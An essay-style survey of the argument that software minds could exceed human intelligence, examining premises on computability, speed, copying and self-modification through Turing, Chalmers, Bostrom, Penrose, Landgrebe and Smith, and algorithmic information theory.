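# Can Computational Intelligence Exceed Human Intelligence? The Argument from Computability, Speed, Copying and Analysable Software

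## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Proponents of the argument from computability think machines could become far more intelligent than people. They start from the claim that intelligence is a kind of information processing, which a computer can carry out as well as a brain can. They add that engineers routinely speed up, copy, read and rewrite software, while nobody can do much of this to a brain. They conclude that a mind made of software need not stay at the human level and could become a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had published several parts of the argument by 1950, and researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind restated it at length in 2026.

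Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. A computer can carry out everything a brain does that matters for intelligence.
2. The scale of intelligence does not end at the human level.
3. Better hardware can run the same program faster.
4. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly, including the contents of its memory.
5. Programmers, or the program itself, can inspect the program and change it.

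Premises 1 and 2 concern only what is possible. The usual support for premise 1 is the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) can work out whatever a person can work out by a mechanical procedure. The mathematical support for premise 2 comes largely from AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. Someone could accept both premises and still doubt that anyone will ever build a machine cleverer than a person. Premises 3 to 5 therefore describe how someone might build one, starting from a machine that roughly matches a person and improving it in ways that do not work on people.

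The other four premises depend on premise 1, but much of the argument still holds without premise 2. A mind that could never be deeper than a human one might still run a thousand times faster, or in a million copies. Rejecting premise 2 weakens premise 5 most, since there is little point in editing a mind towards a level that does not exist.

### Intelligence and digital minds

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition taken from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has very little intelligence in this sense because it pursues only one goal in one environment. The definition does not require consciousness. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, likewise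 measures intelligence by behaviour alone, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life.

A critic can object that intelligence is not a single thing that can be measured. Psychologists disagree about whether *g*, the general factor that correlates with many mental abilities in humans, is a real property or a statistical artefact, and a measure that works for humans might not work for machines. Chalmers answers by making his argument without the word "intelligence". The argument requires a capacity G, such that a system with more G is proportionately better at building systems with still more. It also requires that humans can build something with more G than they have, and that a second capacity, H, which people care about, rises when G rises. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning. This seems a fair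 way round the objection, but someone still has to show the link between G and H separately for each H. Chalmers finds the link easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a computer program. Sotala discusses two kinds, uploads and artificial general intelligence (AGI). An upload is a human mind moved into software by replicating a particular brain. An AGI is a system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks, and it may have little or nothing in common with human psychology. Nobody has uploaded a human being, so discussion now centres on AGI, and in practice on neural networks such as the large language models behind today's chatbots.

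The weights of a neural network are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it does. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly using examples or feedback. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Premise 4 can be illustrated with weights and tokens. The weights are a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Someone who also copies the tokens of a session in progress has the model as it was at that point in the session.

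Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. At the time of Sotala's survey, little was known about how much computing power a mind would need, and the estimates in it ranged from 10¹¹ FLOPS for an efficient design to 10²⁵ for a faithful upload.

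### Three ways to exceed a human, and how many humans

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence* summarises his first form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and, according to the companion entry *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes how the three differ in practice. The outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. A collective superintelligence does best on tasks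 that break into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

These forms correspond fairly well to the premises. Running a program faster gives speed superintelligence, and copying it gives collective superintelligence. Quality superintelligence requires that intelligence above the human level be possible and that there be some way to reach it, most obviously by editing the program. So evidence for one form is not automatically evidence for another. Chalmers goes further and treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a mind that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged has not become more intelligent. The same machine could therefore be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition and only a fast human-level AI by Chalmers's.

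The machine could be compared with individual people or with groups. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, originally chose individuals, defining a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he allowed that a collective could count as a superintelligence, provided it outperformed every present cognitive system.

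Organisations complicate the argument because they already exceed individual humans. Sotala reports James Bach's view that corporations, governments and universities are intelligent agents more powerful than any person, and that AGI would only add to the power they already have. Sotala replies that adding people lets an organisation do more things at once (parallel speed) but doesn't let it get through steps that must follow one another any faster (serial speed). Sotala adds that organisations cannot design new mental faculties for their members, that they lose efficiency as they grow, and that small interest groups can capture them. This is a reasonable answer to Bach, but it also makes organisations the relevant comparison for a machine, since a large firm or a research field routinely outperforms one clever person.

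### From Turing to Bostrom

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing asked whether some imaginable digital computer could do well in the imitation game, where an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His central technical point was universality: a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, so a new task requires only a new program. This is close to premise 1, but getting from such machines to brains takes a further step, and Turing acknowledged that the nervous system is not a machine of this kind.

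Two other premises appear in the same paper, more or less in passing. Some critics held that results in mathematical logic reveal a limitation of machines that human minds don't share. Turing replied that even if some person could outdo a particular machine, there might be "other machines cleverer again, and so on". This is weak support for premise 2, because he was answering a debating point and said only that there "might be" such machines. He was more confident about premise 5, writing that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to serve some purpose better. He placed such things among the "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". Around 1951 he presented the subject to a general audience in the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester.

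In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the process is now called recursive self-improvement. The paper is famous for this passage, but much of it concerns how the brain represents meaning and memory, because Good thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. He expected such a machine by 2000. Twenty years after Good's paper, Ray Solomonoff described a corresponding explosion in speed, in which AIs working as researchers design faster computers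 and then run on them.

Chalmers set out the reasoning as separate premises that opponents could challenge one by one. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least average human level, "AI+" for artificial intelligence beyond the level of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for artificial intelligence as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is extendible, meaning easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Each premise carries the proviso "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of inclination to go on, or deliberate prevention. He considered the objection that humans happen to be at a limit in the space of possible minds, but answered only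 that it has little antecedent plausibility. He put the odds of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat better than even and said that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

Sotala's contribution was a catalogue of advantages, many of which would matter even if no explosion ever happened. He sorted them into four categories:

- Hardware advantages: greater serial speed, greater parallel speed and more memory.
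- Self-improvement advantages: better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and the ability to alter one's own motivation, for instance by removing boredom.
- Co-operative advantages: copying, co-operation between copies with no conflict of interest, clearer communication, and the transfer of skills from one mind to another.
- Human handicaps: errors that come from limited computing power, from modelling every other mind as if it were human, and from the social rewards of holding certain beliefs.

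He acknowledged that the hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, that copying depends on having enough machines to run the copies, and that nearly all the other advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. He left open whether they would be.

Bostrom's book overlaps a good deal with Sotala's catalogue. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his ten advantages. The five hardware advantages are the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a group that includes reliability and lifespan. The five software advantages are ease of editing, ease of copying, shared goals among copies, shared memories, and new modules and algorithms. Bostrom admitted that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers in 2014,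 and that minds could swap memories only if they stored them in a common format, which the first brain emulations would lack. His division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms is the more useful addition, because anyone who uses the term must then say which form they mean.

### The 2026 statement from Google DeepMind

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest current version of the argument, with ASI standing for artificial superintelligence. Its fourteen authors include Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence Sotala used. Nearly all of them work at a company that is trying to build ASI, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

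Genewein and colleagues start from the fact that people have a complete description of a digital mind: its code. From this they derive six advantages over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. The right-hand column below matches each advantage to the premise it most supports, a matching that is not in the paper.

| Advantage | What it amounts to | Premise |
|---|---|---|
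| Input and output speed | Language models already take in several books in seconds | 3 |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power speeds up steps in sequence, or runs more of them side by side | 3 |
| Working memory and memorisation | A system can hold far more in mind at once, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet | 3, loosely |
| Substrate independence | A program can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running | 3 and 4 |
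| Lossless replication | Copying covers both the code and the memory state, so operators can back up, halt and resume a mind | 4 |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | One system can replay what another went through, and identical copies can pool raw learning signals | 4 |

No row corresponds to premise 5, which is a little odd given where the derivation starts. Sotala and Bostrom, by contrast, both put modification near the centre. Genewein and colleagues discuss it elsewhere as recursive improvement, one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. The other three are further scaling, new algorithmic paradigms, and large groups of AI agents.

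Their bar for superintelligence is much higher than Good's. They define AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, though they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them already. A superintelligence has to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually everything that humans do or care about. For example, it must reliably beat tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Even with 10,000 experts, this means beating 100,000 person-years of skilled work within a year. They limit the humans to 2010 technology because humans with unlimited technology could win any such contest by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A system that only matched human experts in every field would fall between AGI and superintelligence.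 The bar is somewhat easier to reach because a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

The paper also concedes some disadvantages. Analogue computation, which works with continuous physical quantities as brains partly do, could in principle use less energy. Digital systems also have to convert signals back and forth to interact with the physical world. Another disadvantage comes from Neil Lawrence, who argues that humans form deep models and abstractions because they communicate so slowly that they have to work out what is essential. A machine without this limit may never need to learn to do this, and so may never learn it. If Lawrence is right, the first advantage in the table is partly a handicap. Genewein and colleagues answer that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they leave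 open whether that is enough.

They are also careful not to overstate the advantages. A superintelligence would still be limited by the speed of light, by experiments that can't be hurried, and by problems that no algorithm can solve. They conclude that artificial intelligence is unlikely to level off at or near the human level, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". With that qualification, the argument depends largely on copying. Their conclusion could hold even if a single digital mind never rose above the human level, so long as enough copies of it could work together well.

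## Can a computer do whatever a brain does?

Premise 1 says that a computer can do everything a brain does that matters for intelligence. Its defenders usually cite the Church-Turing thesis, but a later claim about physics supports it much better. The thesis alone doesn't support the premise, because it concerns people working things out with pencil and paper. Both claims rely on Turing's idea of a computing machine and his discovery of problems that no such machine can solve.

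### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that works on a tape. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes a simple version. The tape is an endless row of cells, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1. A head scans one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the machine either writes in the scanned cell or moves the head one cell to the left or right, and then it may change state. A finite list of rules determines what it does, based on its current state and the contents of the scanned cell. If no rule covers the current combination, the machine halts.

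The four rules below make up a complete Turing machine with two states, A and B. It starts in state A at the left end of its input and turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

| State | Symbol scanned | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Write 1 | B |
| A | 1 | Write 0 | B |
| B | 0 | Move right | A |
| B | 1 | Move right | A |

Suppose the tape holds 101. The machine scans the first 1 in state A, writes a 0 and goes into state B. It then moves right, returns to state A, scans the 0 and writes a 1, and so on. After six steps the tape holds 010 and the head is on a blank cell. No rule covers a blank in state A, so the machine halts. If a fifth rule moved the head right whenever the machine scanned a blank in state A, the machine would never halt, because the blanks never end.

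A list of rules is text, so a programmer can write it as a string of 0s and 1s and put it on another machine's tape. A universal Turing machine takes any Turing machine's rules in this form, together with an input, and does what that machine would have done with the input. It stores the rules on one part of its tape, keeps a copy of the other machine's tape on another part, and looks up the right rule at each step. Ordinary computers are universal in the same way, except that their memory is limited.

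Some problems are beyond every Turing machine. The best known is the halting problem, which is to work out, from a machine's rules and its input, whether the machine will ever halt. Running the machine gives the answer if it does halt. If it is still going after a million steps, though, it might halt on the next one or it might go on for ever. To prove that no machine can solve the problem in every case, suppose that some machine D always gives the right answer:

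1. List all Turing machines in the order of the strings that encode their rules, so that each machine has a number.
2. Use D to build a machine C. Given a number n, C runs D to find out whether machine n halts when its input is n. If D's answer is yes, C goes into an endless loop. If D's answer is no, C halts.
3. C is itself a Turing machine, so it has a number, c.
4. Run C on the input c. If C halts on c, then D's answer was yes, so C loops for ever. If C does not halt on c, then D's answer was no, so C halts.

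Both cases are contradictory, so D cannot exist. This means that no single method works for all machines. It doesn't rule out an answer for any particular machine, and it is easy to see that the five-rule machine above runs for ever.

### Why the Church-Turing thesis is not enough

In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proposed precise definitions of a mechanical procedure. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any such procedure. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea. Turing argued for it by describing a human clerk, then called a "computer", who writes symbols in the squares of a notebook. The clerk can use only finitely many different symbols, because otherwise some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also see only finitely many squares at a glance and has only finitely many "states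 of mind". A Turing machine can reproduce all of this. The other main support for the thesis is that very different systems compute the same functions. Bédard's examples include Church's lambda calculus, the programming language Python and the video game *Minecraft*. A clerk with enough paper can also do whatever a Turing machine does, an idea related to Deutsch's later claim that people are universal explainers.

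The thesis covers what the clerk can do by following rules. It leaves open whether the clerk's brain, which also recognises faces and has new ideas, works by rules at all. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, discusses the mistake of ignoring this gap, using the philosopher Jack Copeland's name for it, the Church-Turing fallacy. People commit the fallacy when they reason that the brain is a mechanism and that a Turing machine can therefore do what the brain does. One of Piccinini's examples comes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute any rule-governed function. The halting problem is a counterexample, because a definite rule fixes the right answer for every machine, but no computer can work out all the answers.

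The thesis applies to brains if they compute in the ordinary sense, in which case a Turing machine could carry out the same computation. But someone has to show that brains compute in this sense, and Piccinini describes two ways in which a Turing machine might fail to match them. Brains might compute functions that no Turing machine can, which philosophers call hypercomputation. Or they might be mechanisms of some other kind that don't compute anything. He thinks the second view fits well with contemporary theoretical neuroscience, much of which explains the brain without mentioning computation.

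Philosophers also disagree about what the thesis covers. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, denies that Turing or Church claimed that Turing machines can compute everything that any machine can. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, replies that they meant machines as well as people, and cites a 1947 lecture in which Turing treated a "rule of thumb" process and a "machine process" as the same thing. But even Müller limits the thesis to digital, step-by-step procedures, and he thinks there is good reason to believe that analogue mechanisms could compute more. If the brain is analogue, the thesis does not cover it on either philosopher's reading.

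### The argument from physics

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, replaced the claim about clerks with the proposal that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist in finite form. By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the system from the simulation, even statistically. He regarded the proposal as an empirical principle, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because nobody can check every possible program to confirm that none simulates a given system. But physicists would have to give it up if a theory that contradicted it passed all its crucial tests.

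Turing machines don't satisfy the principle in this strict form if the world obeys classical physics. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so a physical system has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as physicists knew, it could perfectly simulate any real finite system. The result also matters for ordinary computers because, as Bédard notes, a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time. The version of the principle in common use, the physical Church-Turing thesis, is looser than Deutsch's and requires only that a universal computer can simulate any physical system as closely as one likes.

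With this thesis, the argument for premise 1 is short:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical system as closely as one likes.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain responds to its inputs as a brain would.
4. Therefore a computer can do whatever a brain does that matters for intelligence.

A brain produces intelligent behaviour by turning signals from the senses into signals to the muscles, and a simulation connected to a keyboard or a robot can do the same job. Step 3 therefore survives the objection that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Whether the simulation would be conscious is a separate question. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle, though they think the two are likely to go together in practice on some theories of consciousness.

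Chalmers gives a similar argument about what people will actually do. He writes that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways, and that people will be able to emulate it within centuries. If they do, the result will be artificial intelligence, since an emulation by his definition includes enough internal detail to reproduce the approximate pattern of a person's behaviour. The physical Church-Turing thesis supports the claim that an emulation is possible, but not the claim about when. Someone would still have to scan a brain, find out how its parts behave and build a large enough computer. Chalmers also accepts that emulation alone may not lead beyond the human level, because past a certain point a better emulation matches the brain more closely without being more intelligent.

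One could also deny that the brain is entirely physical. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most important remaining objection, and he has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical. However, the objection only works if a nonphysical process changes what the brain does and nobody could emulate or create that process artificially. He sees little evidence for such a process but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

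### Randomness, noise and precision

Piccinini rejects the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function a physical system generates. Genuinely random processes are an exception, since a Turing machine's rules and input fix everything it does. Premise 1 is easy to repair, because an engineer can connect a computer to a physical source of random numbers, and the simulation needs only to produce each behaviour with the same probability as the brain. Piccinini also objects that the claim is trivial. If it is true of brains, it is also true of the weather and the solar system, so it doesn't explain what is special about minds. This is a good objection to a theory of how minds work, but premise 1 requires only that a computer can produce the behaviour.

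Continuous quantities are a harder problem. If the voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value, its exact value may have infinitely many digits, which no computer can store. The missing digits could matter in principle. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed that a neural network with infinitely precise connection strengths can compute functions that no Turing machine can. For instance, an endless string of digits can encode the answer to every case of the halting problem.

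The usual reason for thinking that brains don't rely on unlimited precision is that they are noisy. The channels that let charged particles into a neuron open and close partly at random, and a synapse often fails to pass on a signal. If this noise makes a neuron's voltage vary by about one per cent from moment to moment, the brain can't use the tenth decimal place to store anything. A simulation that tracks the voltage to a tenth of a per cent, and adds the right kind of noise, ought to behave much as the brain does. Rounding errors may still grow, so the simulation would soon diverge from the particular brain it started from. But a noisy brain would also diverge from its own earlier course if someone could rewind it and let it run again, so the simulation only has to do something that the brain might have done.

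This makes it very likely that finite precision is enough, but it doesn't show how much is needed. A simulation might need to track only neurons, or also the molecules inside them. Physics seems to set an upper limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter occupying one litre, roughly the size of a brain, can represent at most about 10³¹ bits. A simulation that had to store that much would be finite but completely impractical.

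### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that no computer could match human mathematical insight. They relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, provided that a machine can check the proofs. Bédard derives a version of this from the halting problem. Suppose that a trustworthy theory contained, for every program that never halts, a proof that it never halts. A computer could then solve the halting problem by running a program while searching the theory's proofs, because one of the two would eventually give the answer. No computer can solve the halting problem, so some programs run for ever although the theory contains no proof that they do.

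Suppose that a computer program, T, prints exactly the mathematical statements that a certain mathematician could ever establish. Another program, P, reads through T's output and halts if it finds the statement "P never halts". If T printed that statement, P would halt and the statement would be false. So if T makes no mistakes, it never prints the statement, and P never halts. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that P never halts. She has therefore established something that T doesn't print, which contradicts the assumption that T prints everything she could establish. Since the same reasoning works for any T, Lucas and Penrose conclude that she isn't equivalent to any computer program.

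The argument depends on the condition "if T makes no mistakes". Mathematicians make plenty of mistakes, and a program that matched one of them would make the same ones. Turing had already written in 1950 that people give wrong answers too often to be very pleased when a machine does. Careful checking doesn't always catch mistakes either, which matters because a defender might say that the argument is about an ideal mathematician who has checked everything. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on logical principles that seemed secure to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

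Even if the mathematician never contradicts herself, she can conclude that P never halts only if she knows that T is consistent. By assumption, T prints exactly what she can establish, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. She can prove that *if* T is consistent, then P never halts, but T can print that statement too, so she has no advantage over T. She might also be unable to recognise that T matches her own abilities if someone showed her its billions of lines of code. These replies seem to me decisive against the argument as a proof, though they don't show that human insight is computable.

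Chalmers gives a different reply to Penrose, who accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism but thinks that it exploits quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers says that if Penrose is right, engineers could build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. This reply defends the possibility of artificial intelligence but not the argument from computability, because such a system would not be an ordinary program. Premise 4 might fail along with premise 1, since nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Penrose also has to go beyond standard quantum theory, because Deutsch found that his own universal quantum computer can compute only those functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can compute.

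The success of mathematicians does not require their brains to do anything a computer can't. The halting problem rules out only a general method for settling every mathematical question, and mathematicians have no such method. Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, suggests that they find proofs one at a time by searching through combinations of known results, sometimes over generations.

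### Wiedermann's evolving machines

Wiedermann still thinks that minds go beyond Turing's original machine, for a reason unrelated to Gödel. A classical Turing machine has its whole input at the start, and once it halts it carries nothing over to its next run. A mind constantly receives new input, acts on its surroundings and changes as it learns. Wiedermann models this as an endless series of finite machines, each of which inherits some states from the one before. The series need not follow any algorithm. He and the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen proved that such a series is equivalent to an interactive Turing machine with "advice", which is extra information that arrives on a separate tape as the input grows longer and may be impossible for any algorithm to compute.

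With suitable advice, the machine can solve the halting problem. For programs and inputs of a given size, the advice identifies the program that runs longest before it halts. The machine runs that program and counts its steps. Any other program of that size still running after that many steps will never halt.

All the extra power comes from the advice, and the model does not explain how a mind would get it. Wiedermann acknowledges that there is no known realistic way to obtain it systematically. He also holds that any finite mind is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states, which is less powerful than a Turing machine. A program that keeps its memory between conversations and updates its own weights also interacts and learns, so it fits the description as well as a brain does.

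Other proposals for hypercomputation also need something infinite, such as infinite memory or infinitely precise measurement. Müller examines the Zeno machine, which takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for the next, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. Because there is no last step, the steps don't determine the machine's output at the end of that second. Müller argues that adding a rule to determine it leads to contradictions. Some designs rely on unusual regions of spacetime instead, and Piccinini sees little reason to think neurons have access to those.

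Despite his title, Wiedermann expects future machines to solve the problems that people can solve, but faster and more reliably. He argues that they could not become different in kind. He places human-level intelligence no higher than a class of problems called Σ₂, which includes the halting problem. The difficulty of some problems in this class grows faster than any computable function, so even exponentially faster hardware would not solve them. This is an objection to premise 2 rather than premise 1, and it applies only to a superintelligence that has to solve problems no algorithm can solve.

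### Landgrebe and Smith

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, concede more than Lucas or Penrose did. They are strict materialists, and they claim that nobody can know the brain's workings, not that those workings would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Computers run algorithms, algorithms implement models, and they think people cannot obtain an adequate model of anything as complex as a brain. To simulate one from physics, a programmer would need its governing equation and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that keep affecting them. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

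They are right that the physical Church-Turing thesis offers no way to obtain the model, and this is a serious problem for anyone who expects brain emulation soon. Their argument from the number of particles is less persuasive, because an emulation can leave out any detail whose effects are lost in the brain's noise, though nobody knows how much that is. The point about a single history is weaker still, because a real brain has only one history too, and an emulation would not have to predict the world any better than the brain it came from.

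Today's AI systems don't emulate brains, and nobody had to write down the equations of a human brain to train a language model. Landgrebe and Smith have a separate argument against systems that learn from examples, based on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories.

They illustrate the idea with a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps going wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. Almost every player is eventually ruined, even though the average over all possible histories keeps rising.

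Training has a similar weakness, they argue. It reduces a system's average error on past examples, and the usual theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. Human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution. The universal approximation theorem doesn't remove this difficulty. It shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. But it doesn't show that training will find the right weights, and it assumes a single fixed function to approximate.

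These are real limits on what the theory guarantees, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their argument then depends on complexity rather than ergodicity. They list features of complex systems, such as continual evolution and the lack of a stable set of possible states, but they don't prove that these features would make every learning system fail.

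People are the obvious difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith's argument, because a child learns from a limited sample of a changing world and still copes with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can do this, and they define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. Since they also think the brain is physical, they must accept that some physical mechanism has this ability. Evolution produced that mechanism without a model of it. Chalmers argues from this that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without foresight, people should be able to produce it too, and probably much faster. Training a neural network is also a search that can find a mechanism nobody has described. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no program could do what the brain's mechanism does, or that no feasible search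 could find such a program.

Landgrebe and Smith come closest to identifying something a computer can't do when they discuss practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill behind most human behaviour. They say that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. But robots that learn by acting can collect their own data, though nobody knows how far this will take them. A machine also doesn't have to resemble a person to be intelligent. AlphaGo surpassed every human Go player without a model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that Go, unlike life, has fixed rules. It is still disputed whether learning systems can stay reliable while the world keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith confidently predict that such systems can't, but they accept that the flaws they find in AI benchmarks don't prove this.

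### What the physical thesis leaves open

If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, some Turing machine programs, given a source of random numbers, would respond to the world as a human brain does. The thesis doesn't identify these programs or set a useful limit on the time or memory they would need. It would still hold if they took a billion years to answer a simple question. It also doesn't imply that a program must imitate a brain to be intelligent, so the intelligent program that needs the least computation may be nothing like an emulation. Whether anyone can find an intelligent program that is both good enough and fast enough is an engineering question.

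## Does the theory of algorithms leave room above human intelligence?

Premise 2 is that the scale of intelligence does not end at the human level. Testing it requires a scale that isn't defined relative to humans. The best-developed one comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. Hutter used this theory to define AIXI, an agent with the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that he and Legg later proposed. The mathematics shows that some program would score higher than any given person, but not by how much, so evidence about the size of the gap has to come from facts about brains.

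### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record is likely to print it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s. According to Bédard, they wanted to understand induction, information and randomness, respectively.

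The length of a string's shortest program depends on the programming language or, more exactly, on the choice of universal Turing machine. The choice has a limited effect, because a program written in one language can run in a second language if a programmer adds an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, no string is more than 5,000 bits more complex in the second language than in the first. That difference is trivial for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but it could outweigh everything else for a string with a complexity of a hundred bits.

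No program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits, but by definition no short program can print such a string. Bédard traces this reasoning to Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that itself describes the number in nineteen syllables.

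### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff used program lengths to predict what comes next in a sequence. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular 10-bit program has probability 2⁻¹⁰, and each further bit halves the probability. Every program has to mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The probabilities then add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. The proof assigns each program the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. A 10-bit program gets an interval of length 2⁻¹⁰. No two intervals overlap, so their total length cannot exceed 1.

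Solomonoff's prior gives a string x the probability

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. The probability that the symbol y comes next is M(xy) / M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with y.

Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 15. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the shorter program gets 32 times as much weight, or 32/33 of the total, which is about 97 per cent. If the shorter program prints a 1 next and the longer one prints a 0, the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 97 per cent. If a 0 then appears, the shorter program is out and the longer one has all the weight. (In the full definition, infinitely many longer programs also fit the data and take some of the weight.)

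The usual measure of a predictor's error is its log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the actual outcome. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome given a probability of one half. In the example, it would be about 0.04 bits for a 1 and about 5 bits for a 0. The losses over a whole sequence x add up to −log₂ M(x). If a 10-bit program generates the sequence, then M(x) is at least 2⁻¹⁰, because the sum always includes that program. So the total loss never exceeds 10 bits, however long the sequence is. Each wrong guess between 0 and 1 adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so the predictor guesses wrong at most ten times.

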